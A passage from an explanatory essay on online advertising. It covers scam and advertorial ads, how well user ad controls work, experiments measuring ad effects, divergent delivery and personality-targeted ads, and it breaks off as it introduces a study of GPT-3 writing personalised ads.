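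It is harder to say who is responsible. Advertisers included older people in their chosen age ranges more often for deceptive, clickbait and financial ads than for neutral ones. But for 22% of the problematic ads, the advertiser accepted any adult in the United States. Among untargeted ads like these, older participants still saw more problematic ones, by almost eight points. Ali and colleagues conclude that Facebook's delivery system was at least partly responsible. That seems right, though the study cannot show what the system was responding to. Older people may have clicked more on such ads, or the advertisers may have asked for clicks and paid well for them. The researchers could not see advertisers' budgets or ads shown on phones, and they collected their data before the anti-scam work that Meta now cites.

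### Advertorials on news sites

Harmful ads can reach people without using a personal profile. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied advertorials, which are ads written to look like news articles. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the researchers' software visited 450 news sites from around the world five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the United States. It collected and followed 186,124 ad links. The researchers counted an advertorial as problematic only if the page had the typical structure, such as a comment section or a buried disclaimer, and a second test found its web domain suspicious.

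Just over a third of sites carried ads that led to such pages, including The Guardian, Euronews and CNN. The true number is probably higher, because in a manual check the method produced no false positives but missed about 40% of the advertorials. Health products and services were the subject of 44.5% of the problematic advertorials but only 6% of ordinary ads. The software found 223 advertorial domains from the American location, about two and a half times as many as from either European one. Most of the ads came through two companies, Taboola and Outbrain, which fill the boxes of recommended links around news articles.

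Many of the pages had disclaimers identifying them as ads. The most common one, on roughly half of the domains, states that the page is an advertisement and not a news publication. But the median disclaimer was 96% of the way down the page, and 42% of disclaimers had too little contrast with the background to meet the accessibility standard for legible text. Some pages asked visitors for their age, weight and height to recommend a suitable product, but recommended the same product to everyone.

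The software used a clean browser on every visit, so the ad companies had no browsing history to use for targeting. The study therefore cannot show whether advertorials for joint pain or weight loss reach people with those concerns. It does show that contextual advertising, which is better for privacy, does not by itself keep out deceptive ads. The publisher and the ad network still earn money when a reader clicks on one.

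### When does it pay to steer a buyer?

A platform can also harm its users for profit even when the products are honest, by favouring whichever one earns it more. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, analyse this with a mathematical model of a shopping site. The site sells a familiar product and a new one, and earns a higher commission on the new one. It knows which product suits the buyer better and decides which she sees first. She can buy that one at once or spend time and effort to look at the other. Some buyers, whom the paper calls captives, cannot spare the time or effort to look at the second product.

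In an invented example, the familiar product is worth 50 to the buyer. The new one is worth 100 if it suits her and nothing if it doesn't, and looking further costs her 20. If she sees the new product first, moving on to the familiar one leaves her with 50 − 20 = 30. She will therefore settle for the new product if she thinks it has at least a 30% chance of suiting her. Without the search cost, she would want at least a 50% chance, and the site can exploit that gap.

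Suppose she starts out believing the chance is 20%, reviews settle the question half the time, and one buyer in five is a captive. If buyers don't know how the site orders its products, the site does best by always putting the new one first. It then sells the new product to 28% of buyers: all the captives, plus the other buyers whose reviews show that it suits them. Buyers aren't fooled, since they expect the profitable product to come first and learn nothing from its position, but the site still benefits from the effort it takes to look further.

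If buyers understand the algorithm, the site can do better by making the first position informative. It shows the new product first to everyone it suits and to 58% of the others. Seeing it first now raises a buyer's estimate of the chance that it suits her from 20% to exactly 30%, so she settles for it unless the reviews warn her off. Sales of the new product rise to 48%. Buyers gain too, because anyone who sees the familiar product first can be sure it is the right one for her.

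Transparency does not always help buyers. If they think the new product is very unlikely to suit them (below 12% with these numbers), the site does the reverse and shows the familiar product first to everyone the new one would suit. Buyers with time to spare take this as a sign to keep looking, while captives end up with the wrong product. Transparency also fails to help if the site can send a separate recommendation and buyers understand how it is made. The site then puts all the information into the recommendation and always shows the profitable product first, which leaves buyers no better off than under secrecy.

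The model concerns the order in which products are shown, and it would probably exaggerate the power of an ad in a social feed, where scrolling past takes almost no effort. It also covers only a single purchase, whereas a real platform wants its users to return and has to deal with advertisers and governments.

### Trust, advertisers and fines

Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's work on ad integrity, thinks tolerating scams is bad for the company. He told Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, that people who distrust ads respond to them less, which hurts every advertiser. The argument is sound in principle, but the damage seems to be slow. According to an internal memo described by Rijo (2026) in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*, users distrusted Meta but kept logging in. Meanwhile,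 Meta's quarterly ad revenue had grown by 27%, to $59.36 billion. Revenue might have grown faster without the scams, but a manager looking at those figures would see no reason to act.

Legitimate advertisers have more leverage, and they use it to protect their own interests. In 2022, Meta told its staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. An ad for a fake cure sold under an invented name did not carry that risk.

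Large enough fines could outweigh the profit from harmful ads. Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. In a November 2024 document, they wrote that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, which "almost certainly exceeds" the cost of any settlement. According to the document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

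Meta complied when it faced a bigger threat in Taiwan, where regulators told it to verify the identity of all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Its staff had calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%, though it had also introduced other measures, including its own software to scan ads. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. However, the delivery system then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which shifted some of the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

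Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue (almost $8 billion at the 2024 level). It decided not to do so unless lawmakers required it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue already comes from verified advertisers. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had covered more than 90% of them.

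Pressure on Meta grew in 2026. In February, members of the US Congress in the bipartisan Stop Scams Caucus (2026) asked the company how much it spends on preventing fraud and how often it responds to complaints. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports lawsuits against the company by the Consumer Federation of America in April, California's Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island in October. Rhode Island wants Meta to hand over its profits from scam ads, which would remove the incentive more directly than a fixed fine. Its complaint cites an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. These allegations are unproven and draw partly on the Reuters stories, so they do not independently confirm that reporting.

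Meta joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries in an operation against West African scam networks. In *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026), Meta describes the operation as the largest of its kind. Such operations target the criminals but do not change the rules for accepting ads.

The European Union's case targets those rules. On 3 December 2026, regulators announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads had appeared billions of times in the EU, and Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. The Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings,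 according to the Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, or nearly ten times the penalties its staff had planned for. A one-time fine of that size would exceed a single year's revenue from the higher-risk scam ads, but those ads bring in money every year.

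## How much control do people have over the ads they see?

Regulators can fine a platform for harmful ads, but someone who dislikes the ads on her phone today has to rely on the platform's many settings. If those settings work, critics overstate how hard it is for viewers to change what they see.

Control can mean having a say in what data companies collect, whether they use it to choose ads, or which ads appear. A person can have one kind of control without the others. For example, someone who pays for an ad-free plan sees no ads, but the company may still record what she does, and someone who refuses all tracking still sees ads.

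| Control over | Tool | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Consent banner | Whether a site may use tracking cookies | What a platform records about logged-in users |
| Data | Browser opt-out signal | Sends each site a request not to sell or share data | Sites that ignore the request |
| Data | Activity log | Lets people delete or stop one company's records | Records that other companies hold |
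| Use | Personalisation switch | Stops the company matching ads to the person | The number of ads |
| Use | Ad-topic setting | Stops advertisers selecting the person by that topic | The platform's own predictions |
| Ads | "Hide this ad" | Removes one ad | Similar ads from other advertisers |
| Ads | Ad blocker | Stops the browser loading ads, and often trackers | Ads inside apps |
| Ads | Paid ad-free plan | Removes the ads | Often, the data collection |

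Some trackers keep working after people refuse cookies. Some companies let people avoid tracking only if they pay, which has led to a legal dispute over "pay or consent".

### Using the activity log

Google lets account holders see and delete its records of their searches, the videos they watch and the places they go, or stop it from keeping them. In 2021, it saved search and browsing activity for 18 months and YouTube history for 36 months by default, and left location history off. Alashwali (2026) reanalysed interviews from August 2021 with 30 account holders in Saudi Arabia in *Users' Activity Logs*. During the interviews, which lasted about half an hour, the interviewer asked people to log in and look at what Google had saved.

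Most participants had kept the default settings, and most knew little or nothing about the controls. Yet most said it was unacceptable for Google or its partners to use their search and browsing records to show them ads. One man thought changing the settings would make no difference, and another participant was afraid it would break their email. Several believed they were protecting themselves by clearing their browser history, using private browsing or using a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address). None of these erases what Google has already saved to the account.

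People also liked the log, which they used to find a page again or to check what their children had watched. One woman said tailored ads had led her to a cheaper shop. The sample was small and recruited through a researcher's university mailing list and social networks, so it is weak evidence of how common each view is. But low use of the controls also occurs outside Saudi Arabia. In a study by Farke and colleagues, cited by Alashwali, only 36% of participants had ever visited Google's activity page.

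### Switching personalisation off

People who find the setting to turn off ad personalisation may get worse ads. In *More and Scammier Ads*, Mai, Coelho and colleagues (2025) ran automated YouTube accounts in five countries, all registered to the same fictional 34-year-old man. Three accounts at a time watched the same 400 videos. One kept Google's default settings, one had activity saving turned off, and one had both activity saving and ad personalisation turned off. The researchers repeated this six times for each of five types of video and classified the ads that played before the videos.

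The switch worked in one respect, as Google's explanations for the ads mentioned only the time of day and the viewer's general location when personalisation was off. But the account with personalisation off saw 1.30 times as many ads as the default account, and the share that the researchers judged predatory, such as get-rich-quick schemes and fake software updates, rose from 2.5% to nearly 9%. Their statistical model gives a smaller increase in that share, of 2.7 times. Combined with the larger number of ads, that still means about three and a half times as many predatory ads per video. One in four ads on conspiracy videos was predatory. The increase could have been due to chance in Canada and on children's videos. Stopping the activity log without changing the personalisation switch had almost the same effect as turning both off.

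The ad auction may explain this. A bank that would pay well to reach a likely customer can't identify one among anonymous viewers, so it bids less, and the slot goes to an advertiser willing to reach anyone at a low price. Mai and colleagues offer this as speculation because they could not see the bids. Their test accounts also had short histories and were never used to click on an ad. Turning personalisation off might help someone who has clicked on scam ads and is shown more of them as a result.

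### Asking for fewer ads on one topic

Many people want only to stop seeing ads about one painful subject. *The Distressing Ads That Persist* (Gak, Olojo and Salehi, 2022) studied how targeted weight-loss ads harm people with histories of disordered eating. In *Recovery in a disordered world*, the British charity Beat reports that 64% of the 182 people it surveyed, all with experience of eating disorders, felt that harmful ads targeted them personally. This is weak evidence of targeting, since diet ads are common and people who dread them are likely to notice them, but it is better evidence that people cannot avoid the ads. Many participants in Beat's research said that ads had reinforced their illness rather than caused it, though one said their disorder "spiraled" after they bought diet pills from a pop-up ad.

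Topic settings are meant to let people limit ads on particular subjects, but tests of them have had mixed results. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), removing online dating from a Google profile's interests cut the number of dating ads from 109 to 34, but removing fitness did not significantly reduce fitness ads.

EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021) describes the case of Joanna, a young mother in Poland who had lost a parent to cancer and kept seeing Facebook ads about cancer and gravely ill children. The digital rights group Panoptykon analysed more than 2,000 of her ads over two months and found that about one in five concerned health. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder". When she disabled them, ads that advertisers had aimed at those interests stopped, but Facebook inferred new ones, such as "Intensive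 Care Unit". The number of disturbing ads fluctuated and ended near its original level. The study covered only one person, was done by a group that campaigns against such advertising, and could not show what she would have seen if she had left her settings unchanged.

In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) recruited 201 Facebook users and randomly assigned some of them to choose "See less" for ads about either parenting or body weight control. All participants submitted the ads they saw in three rounds, about a week apart. The researchers asked people who had seen no ads on their topic to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers or WeightWatchers, because such visits would normally lead to ads on that topic.

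| Share of ads on the topic | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, no change | 2.9% | 16.1% |

People who chose "See less" did better on average than those who didn't, by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for body weight. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with at most 22 ads per person and only 74 people using the control, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The paper's conclusion that the control is ineffective is therefore too strong. The study does show that "See less" is far from stopping the ads entirely, since people who had asked for fewer weight-loss ads saw three times as many after visiting a few websites.

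Castleman and Korolova blame the move to automated targeting. Facebook promises that after someone chooses "See less" for a topic, advertisers cannot target her by her interest in it, but advertisers who use Advantage+ don't have to name an interest. Removing "weight loss" from her interests may therefore not change the delivery system's prediction of whether she will buy a diet plan. This explanation fits Joanna's experience, although the study did not test it directly.

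### Hiding, skipping, liking

Hiding an ad is the most direct way for viewers to say they don't want to see it. On Instagram, this removes the ad and counts against its quality score. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested a comparable button, TikTok's "Not Interested", on ordinary videos rather than ads. They trained automated accounts to like cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies of each account so that accounts with the same history could behave differently.

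In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them and just under 5% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The button worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 longer runs that followed. But when accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again, it came back in 11 of 15 runs. That is reasonable for someone who has rediscovered cooking, but a person trying to give up gambling can undo weeks of effort by watching a few videos on a bad evening. Topics came back less often after "Not Interested", but TikTok puts that button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many people will never find it.

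A platform can respond to a clear refusal, but it may not do the same for ads. It loses little by replacing an unwanted cooking video, whereas replacing the winning ad means showing one that scored lower in the auction.

Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok's ads in *From Scroll to Sale*. Between March and April 2026, their 56 automated accounts viewed 80,169 videos, 30% of which were ads. That share includes posts on which a creator earns commission, as well as ads that companies buy through an auction.

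In the first of two experiments, 32 accounts ran on identical cheap phones. Some accounts only scrolled, while the others liked, commented on or shared one video in ten.

| Behaviour | Ads as a share of videos |
|---|---|
| Scrolling only | 25.7% |
| Commenting | 25.9% |
| Liking | 30.8% |
| Sharing | 35.2% |

The differences for liking and sharing were statistically significant. Commenting may have made no difference because the accounts posted only random emojis, which TikTok could have treated as odd behaviour. Accounts that interacted with more ads also saw more ads, but this is weak evidence that interacting with ads brings more of them, since an account that reacts to a random tenth of what it sees will react to more ads if it is shown more.

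The second experiment put 24 accounts on phones costing $80, $499 and $924, using phone price as a stand-in for income. The cheapest phones showed the most ads (33.9% of videos) and the most expensive showed the fewest (29.1%), but the effect of price was not statistically significant. Among ads that mentioned a discount, the median discount was 45% on the cheapest phones and 20% on the most expensive. The larger discounts were not necessarily better bargains, because many of these ads gave no price. The effect of age was clearer, and accounts registered as 26 years old saw more ads than those registered as 46.

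Sabri and colleagues see some hope in the finding that behaviour mattered more than demographics, because people can change their behaviour. But someone who shares videos with friends would have to stop doing so to avoid about ten extra ads in every hundred videos, which is a lot to give up, and she could not learn this from any setting.

People can avoid these bargains by using an ad blocker, at least in a browser. But Adblock Plus has an "Acceptable Ads" feature that lets through ads classed as less disruptive. NYU Tandon's *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds* reports that, in an analysis of more than 1,200 ads in the United States and Germany, people using this feature saw 13.6% more problematic ads than people with no blocker. In the underlying paper, Roongta and colleagues (2025) add that the ads a browser receives can reveal its ad blocker settings, which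 helps companies recognise that browser again.

### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

People could use these tools better if they knew why an ad had appeared. Facebook's explanations list what the advertiser selected and, since 2023, some of the viewer's own activity. Castleman and Korolova examined the listed advertiser selections for ads about local things such as houses, events and clinics. For 67% of these ads, the explanation listed only generic selections, such as adults in the United States. This may well be accurate, since an advertiser can leave the whole country selected and let the software find the right town. But it doesn't explain why a particular person saw the ad or identify anything that person could switch off.

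Google's explanations for ads name a category, such as "your age", but not the value the advertiser chose. Google also has a page that shows people some of what it has inferred about them, but Mai and colleagues note that the page is available only while personalisation is on. On TikTok, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou found that up to 40% of explanations for recommended videos were wrong. One account that had never commented on anything received the explanation "You commented on similar videos". The researchers did not test TikTok's explanations for ads.

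### When the tools work and choice still fails

Even if every switch worked as labelled, people would face too many of them. *Informed Consent* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), written about ten years before its publication date, cites a calculation that reading the privacy policy of every website one visits would take several weeks a year. A British shop once added a clause to its terms that gave it the customer's immortal soul. Few customers opted out, although doing so earned them a £5 voucher, and 7,500 agreed to the clause. Many sites also block anyone who rejects tracking. Someone who wants to read a page now will probably accept, because the loss of privacy is distant and hard to picture.

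Ads chosen using other people's data are harder to avoid, because people can't prevent them by guarding their own data. If a woman deletes her history, refuses every cookie and then watches a video about joint pain, the platform can still choose her ad based on what earlier viewers of that video clicked on and bought. Mai and colleagues suspect that YouTube does something like this, because the share of predatory ads varied with the type of video even when personalisation was off.

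Most of the rest get the default settings, which companies can change. An old setting had kept personalised ads off YouTube for some accounts. In *Update regarding ads on YouTube* (2025), Google called the setting redundant and told these account holders that they might soon see personalised ads. Anyone who wanted to keep them off would have to visit another page, according to Cord Cutters News' *YouTube Will Soon Use Your Personal Data to Show Ads*. Google reasonably argued that one set of controls is simpler than two, but people who did nothing ended up with more targeting than before.

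### What does a low opt-out rate prove?

Defenders of targeting argue that people are free to opt out, that few bother to, and that ads pay for services people would otherwise have to buy. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) argues for stricter law in the dissertation *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, but grants that advertising funds an "astonishing amount" of the internet and that many people prefer targeted ads to random ones. A later article questions whether funding the internet through ads requires tracking, since contextual ads also bring in money.

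Some people who never change the settings are surely content. In the study by Farke and colleagues, participants tended to feel less concerned about Google's data collection after looking at their own records. One of Alashwali's interviewees kept personalisation on because without it she saw "annoying or inappropriate" ads, and the YouTube experiment gives her complaint some support. Her choice was sensible, but it is weak evidence that she likes being profiled, because the alternative was worse ads.

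Others keep the defaults but object to them. Most of the 30 interviewees kept Google's defaults, and most rejected the use of their records for ads. Alashwali defines "most" as at least 55%, which here means at least 17 people, so at least four must have done both. Keeping the defaults would be convincing evidence that they didn't really mind if they knew the settings existed and expected them to work, since it is easy to disapprove in an interview and changing the settings takes only five minutes. But the customers who signed away their souls had a clear notice, an easy way to opt out and a £5 reward for doing so, and nobody takes their failure to opt out as evidence that they wanted to sell.

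High refusal rates would also be ambiguous. Apple requires iPhone apps to ask permission to track users, but a user may tap "no" with as little thought as she gives to tapping "accept" on a cookie banner. In a fairer test, people would learn what the company collects, choose between two equally easy buttons and see ads of the same quality whichever they pressed.

Zuiderveen Borgesius would rather rely less on choice and proposes that lawmakers consider banning the use of health data for behavioural targeting, even when people agree to it. Food law similarly protects shoppers from dangerous ingredients without relying on their consent. A ban on using health data would protect Joanna without requiring her to find the right settings menu, provided that it also covered the platform's own predictions. The ban would need a boundary, and Zuiderveen Borgesius leaves open whether it should cover daily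 visits to a website with gluten-free recipes.

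## How much do targeted ads change what people buy?

Banning a kind of targeting reduces advertisers' sales only if the ads cause sales, which is harder to establish than it appears from their own reports. Suppose a shoe shop shows an ad to a million people and 2.0% of them buy shoes. The platform's results page, or dashboard, may attribute all 20,000 sales to the ad. But suppose the platform also withheld the ad from a random group in the same audience, and 1.8% of that group bought shoes. The ad's incremental effect, the increase it caused in the purchase rate, is then only 0.2 percentage points, or about 2,000 sales. The other 18,000 or so buyers would have bought shoes without seeing the ad.

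Marketers often express the result as lift, which is the incremental effect divided by the purchase rate without the ad. Here the lift is 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or 11%. If the campaign cost $40,000 and the shop makes $10 on each sale, the sales on the dashboard imply a profit of $160,000, but counting only the sales the ad caused gives a loss of $20,000.

### Why the random group matters

An easier method is to compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that sells audience measurement, called this method "straightforward" and reported a 300% improvement among people who had seen an ad. Lewis and Rao point out in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) that if ads worked that well, they should have cost at least ten times as much as they did.

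People who see an ad differ from people who don't, even before the ad is shown. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, give three reasons. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more things online. The delivery system selects people it predicts will buy. The auction also biases who sees the ad, because whether an advertiser wins the chance to reach someone depends on what rival advertisers will pay to reach the same person.

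A lift test avoids all three. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes how Facebook runs one. Facebook randomly assigns everyone in the shop's audience to a test group or a control group, and enters the shop's ad in the auction for both. When the ad wins, Facebook shows it to people in the test group but shows people in the control group the runner-up, which for the average viewer in the earlier auction example would be the bank's ad. People in the control group therefore see what they would have seen if the shop had not advertised.

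Some people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't open the app or because the shop loses every auction for them. Leaving them out would bring back the original bias, so researchers compare the two whole groups, then divide the difference in purchase rates by the share of the test group that saw the ad. In the median experiment that Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer studied, that share was 77%. If the purchase rate in such a test group is 0.154 percentage points higher than in the control group, the effect on those who saw the ad is 0.154 ÷ 0.77, or 0.2 percentage points.

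### Small effects and erratic shoppers

Even a perfectly random test may fail to give a useful answer. An ad costs so little per person that it can pay for itself with an effect too small to distinguish from the normal variation in people's spending. Lewis and Rao examined this problem in 25 experiments, run with Yahoo, in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on ads.

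Statisticians judge such a test by its t-statistic, which compares the effect with the random error in measuring it. For two groups of N people each:

t = √(N ÷ 2) × (effect ÷ standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much spending varies from person to person. An expected t of about 3 makes for a dependable test.

Lewis and Rao used median figures from the retailers to construct a typical campaign. It costs 14 cents per person, and they assume that the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person, or 5% of the $7 average for the period. But most people buy nothing and a few spend a great deal, so the standard deviation is $75. With a million people in each group, the expected t-statistic is 3.3, enough to show that the ad affected sales. With 100,000 in each group it is 1.04,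 and the test will fail to detect the effect of this profitable campaign about three times in four.

Finding out whether the campaign made money is harder still. It breaks even at 28 cents, so the retailer has to tell 35 cents from 28. By the same formula, that takes more than 20 million people in each group. Only three of the 25 real experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from no return at all. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. Lewis and Rao warn that the findings may not carry over to small firms or new products.

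They also calculate how misleading a comparison without random groups can be. An ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 per sale breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They say that if the people targeted were already 10% more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the effect of the ad. This is correct only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which is a very large gap, though they call it a "very modest degree of targeting". Even a much smaller gap can hide the ad's effect. If 2% of people would buy without the ad, and the targeted people are a tenth more likely to, the gap is 0.2 percentage points, or 12 times the effect of the ad.

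### What did the large experiments find?

This problem is acute for search ads, since someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably on her way to eBay already. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested what happened when eBay stopped paying for search ads, in an experiment randomised across American media markets. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, because people clicked on the free link instead. Ads on other searches did win some new and occasional customers, but most of the spending went on regular customers who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative. A little-known shop could get a very different result, because it has few regular customers and its free link may appear far down the search results.

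Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues used Facebook data for a broader test of whether statistical methods could replace random groups. They took 15 experiments from 2015 and tried to recover the results without using the control groups. Although they had details about each user that most advertisers never see, in half of the experiments the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three, whichever method they used. The estimates were usually too high, though a few were much too low.

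Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise with 663 experiments that ran between November 2019 and March 2020, and with more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond. One method, matching, compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't but had a similar predicted chance of seeing it. The other, double machine learning, predicts both who sees the ad and who buys, then measures how the parts that the predictions don't explain are related. The table gives the median lift.

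| Outcome | Random control group | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, usually a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A 5% lift means that of every 105 people who saw the ad and bought, about 100 would have bought without it. A dashboard that credits the ad with all 105 buyers overstates its effect by a factor of 21. Ads also seem much better at getting people to look than at getting them to buy, so clicks and page views are a poor guide to sales.

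A 5% lift can still be profitable, since the same increase gave Lewis and Rao's typical retailer a 25% return. Small effects also add up across a large audience. If 2% of five million viewers would buy anyway, a 5% lift means 5,000 extra sales. Sales figures don't show whether the buyers are glad of those purchases.

The figure comes from large advertisers on Facebook who chose to run a test. Every campaign had at least a million people in its test group, and the researchers used only outcomes with at least 5,000 conversions in that group. About a third of the "final steps" were registrations or app launches, which take less commitment than a purchase. The data are nearly seven years old. Delivery models have improved since then, which may have raised the lift or only made the software better at finding people who were going to buy anyway.

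The auction formula gives some reason to suspect the second, because it favors viewers with a high chance of buying, whatever the cause. Suppose an ad raises one viewer's chance of buying from 10% to 10.1%, and another's from 0.1% to 1%. The increase is nine times as large for the second viewer, but a system that ranks people by their chance of buying after seeing the ad will score the first about ten times higher. Remarketing, which shows shoes to people who have just looked at shoes, relies heavily on viewers of the first kind. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer found that estimates of ads' effects made without a control group were less accurate for remarketing than for campaigns aimed at new customers.

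These experiments compare showing an ad with showing no ad, so none of them isolates the effect of targeting. To measure that effect, an advertiser would have to run one lift test on a targeted audience and another on a broad one, then compare the extra sales per dollar spent on ads.

### When two ads reach different people

Advertisers often want to know which of two ads works better, but comparing random groups can mislead them. The meal-kit company from the first section could run an A/B test of its pictures with and without children. The test would split people at random, but the delivery system would still select who in each half sees the ad, and it would do so separately for each picture.

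Suppose a company advertises a subscription with two pictures, one of which shows children. Whichever picture they see, 3% of parents and 1% of other people subscribe. The ad system predicts that parents will like the picture with children, so parents make up 70% of that picture's viewers but only 30% of the other's. As a result, 2.4% of the first picture's viewers subscribe, compared with 1.6% of the second's. The company concludes that showing children raises sales by half, even though the two pictures are equally persuasive.

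This is divergent delivery, which *The A-B Test Deception* defines as targeting algorithms delivering each ad to "its own optimized mix of users". A company that only wants more subscriptions from that platform may not care, since it gets the picture and its audience together. The difference matters if the company plans to put the winning picture on a billboard. The flaw is serious for anyone studying persuasion because, as Braun explains in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), the effect of the ad cannot be separated from the effect of the algorithm that chose its viewers. Giving each picture its own control group makes each lift correct for the people who saw that picture, but the pictures still reached different mixes of people.

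Researchers still run into this problem. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, published in June 2026, acknowledges signs that Meta did not distribute its ads at random. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a set of recommendations from 31 researchers, warns that ad delivery may not count as random assignment and mentions assigning whole geographical districts to one treatment or another instead. This works but requires many districts.

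### Ads matched to personality

Divergent delivery is also central to a dispute about psychological targeting. The best-known evidence comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), in which the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues reported three field studies on Facebook. Their ads, described in the second section, reached over 3.5 million people. Ads that suited the viewer's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that clashed with it or were not personalised.

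Advertisers could not select Facebook users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their "likes" instead. They had found, for example, that people who liked the rapper Shwayze tended to be extraverts and that fans of the television series *Stargate SG-1* tended to be introverts. One such like was enough to place a user in a target audience.

In the first study, researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to more than three million women. The version for extraverts showed a woman in bold make-up at a party, with taglines such as "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are", according to the British Psychological Society. The version for introverts showed a woman in a dressing gown with natural make-up, with taglines such as "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Both audiences received both versions, so the researchers could compare matched ads with mismatched ones. Netimperative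 (2017) reports that women who saw a matching ad were 54% more likely to buy. The other two studies, which matched a crossword app to openness to experience and a shooting game to introversion, had similar results.

The 54% figure is based on a small number of purchases. The beauty campaign brought in just over 10,000 clicks and 390 purchases, according to WARC, or about one purchase for every 8,000 women. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, the matched ads produced about 236 of those purchases and the mismatched ads about 154. With counts that small, chance alone would put the true advantage anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The study had no group that saw no ad, so it can't show how many of the 390 purchases would have happened anyway. A mismatched ad may also do worse than an ordinary one, in which case part of the 54% comes from mismatching lowering sales rather than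 matching raising them.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. Facebook had decided which women within each audience saw which ad, so delivery was not random. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

The design protects against the simplest forms of the problem. If extraverts buy more make-up than introverts, or if the party ad works better on everyone, the difference affects matched and mismatched ads equally and cancels out. Delivery could create the result only if it showed the party ad to likelier buyers among extraverts and the dressing-gown ad to likelier buyers among introverts, and did something similar for two apps.

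Matching ads could appear to sell more than mismatched ads even if neither type persuades anyone. Suppose that regular make-up buyers have a 0.05% chance of ordering and other women have a 0.01% chance, whichever ad they see. If regular buyers are 45% of the viewers of matching ads but only 20% of the viewers of mismatched ads, the purchase rates will be 0.028% and 0.018%, so the matching ads will appear to sell over 50% more. Delivery software could produce this difference in audiences if extraverted regular buyers clicked more on the party ad and the software then showed it to more women like them.

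Even this explanation assumes that people click more on ads that suit them, so the studies are reasonable evidence that personality affects which ads appeal to people, but poor evidence of how many extra purchases the matching caused. The 54% figure therefore doesn't support critics who cite it as proof of a new power over consumers, or agencies that cite it in sales pitches.

### Can a language model write the ads?

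Psychological targeting used to require a copywriter to write a version of each ad for each type of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do this from a one-line prompt. For instance, they asked GPT-3 for an iPhone ad "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and changed the adjectives to get the other versions. Participants then rated the ads and took a personality test.

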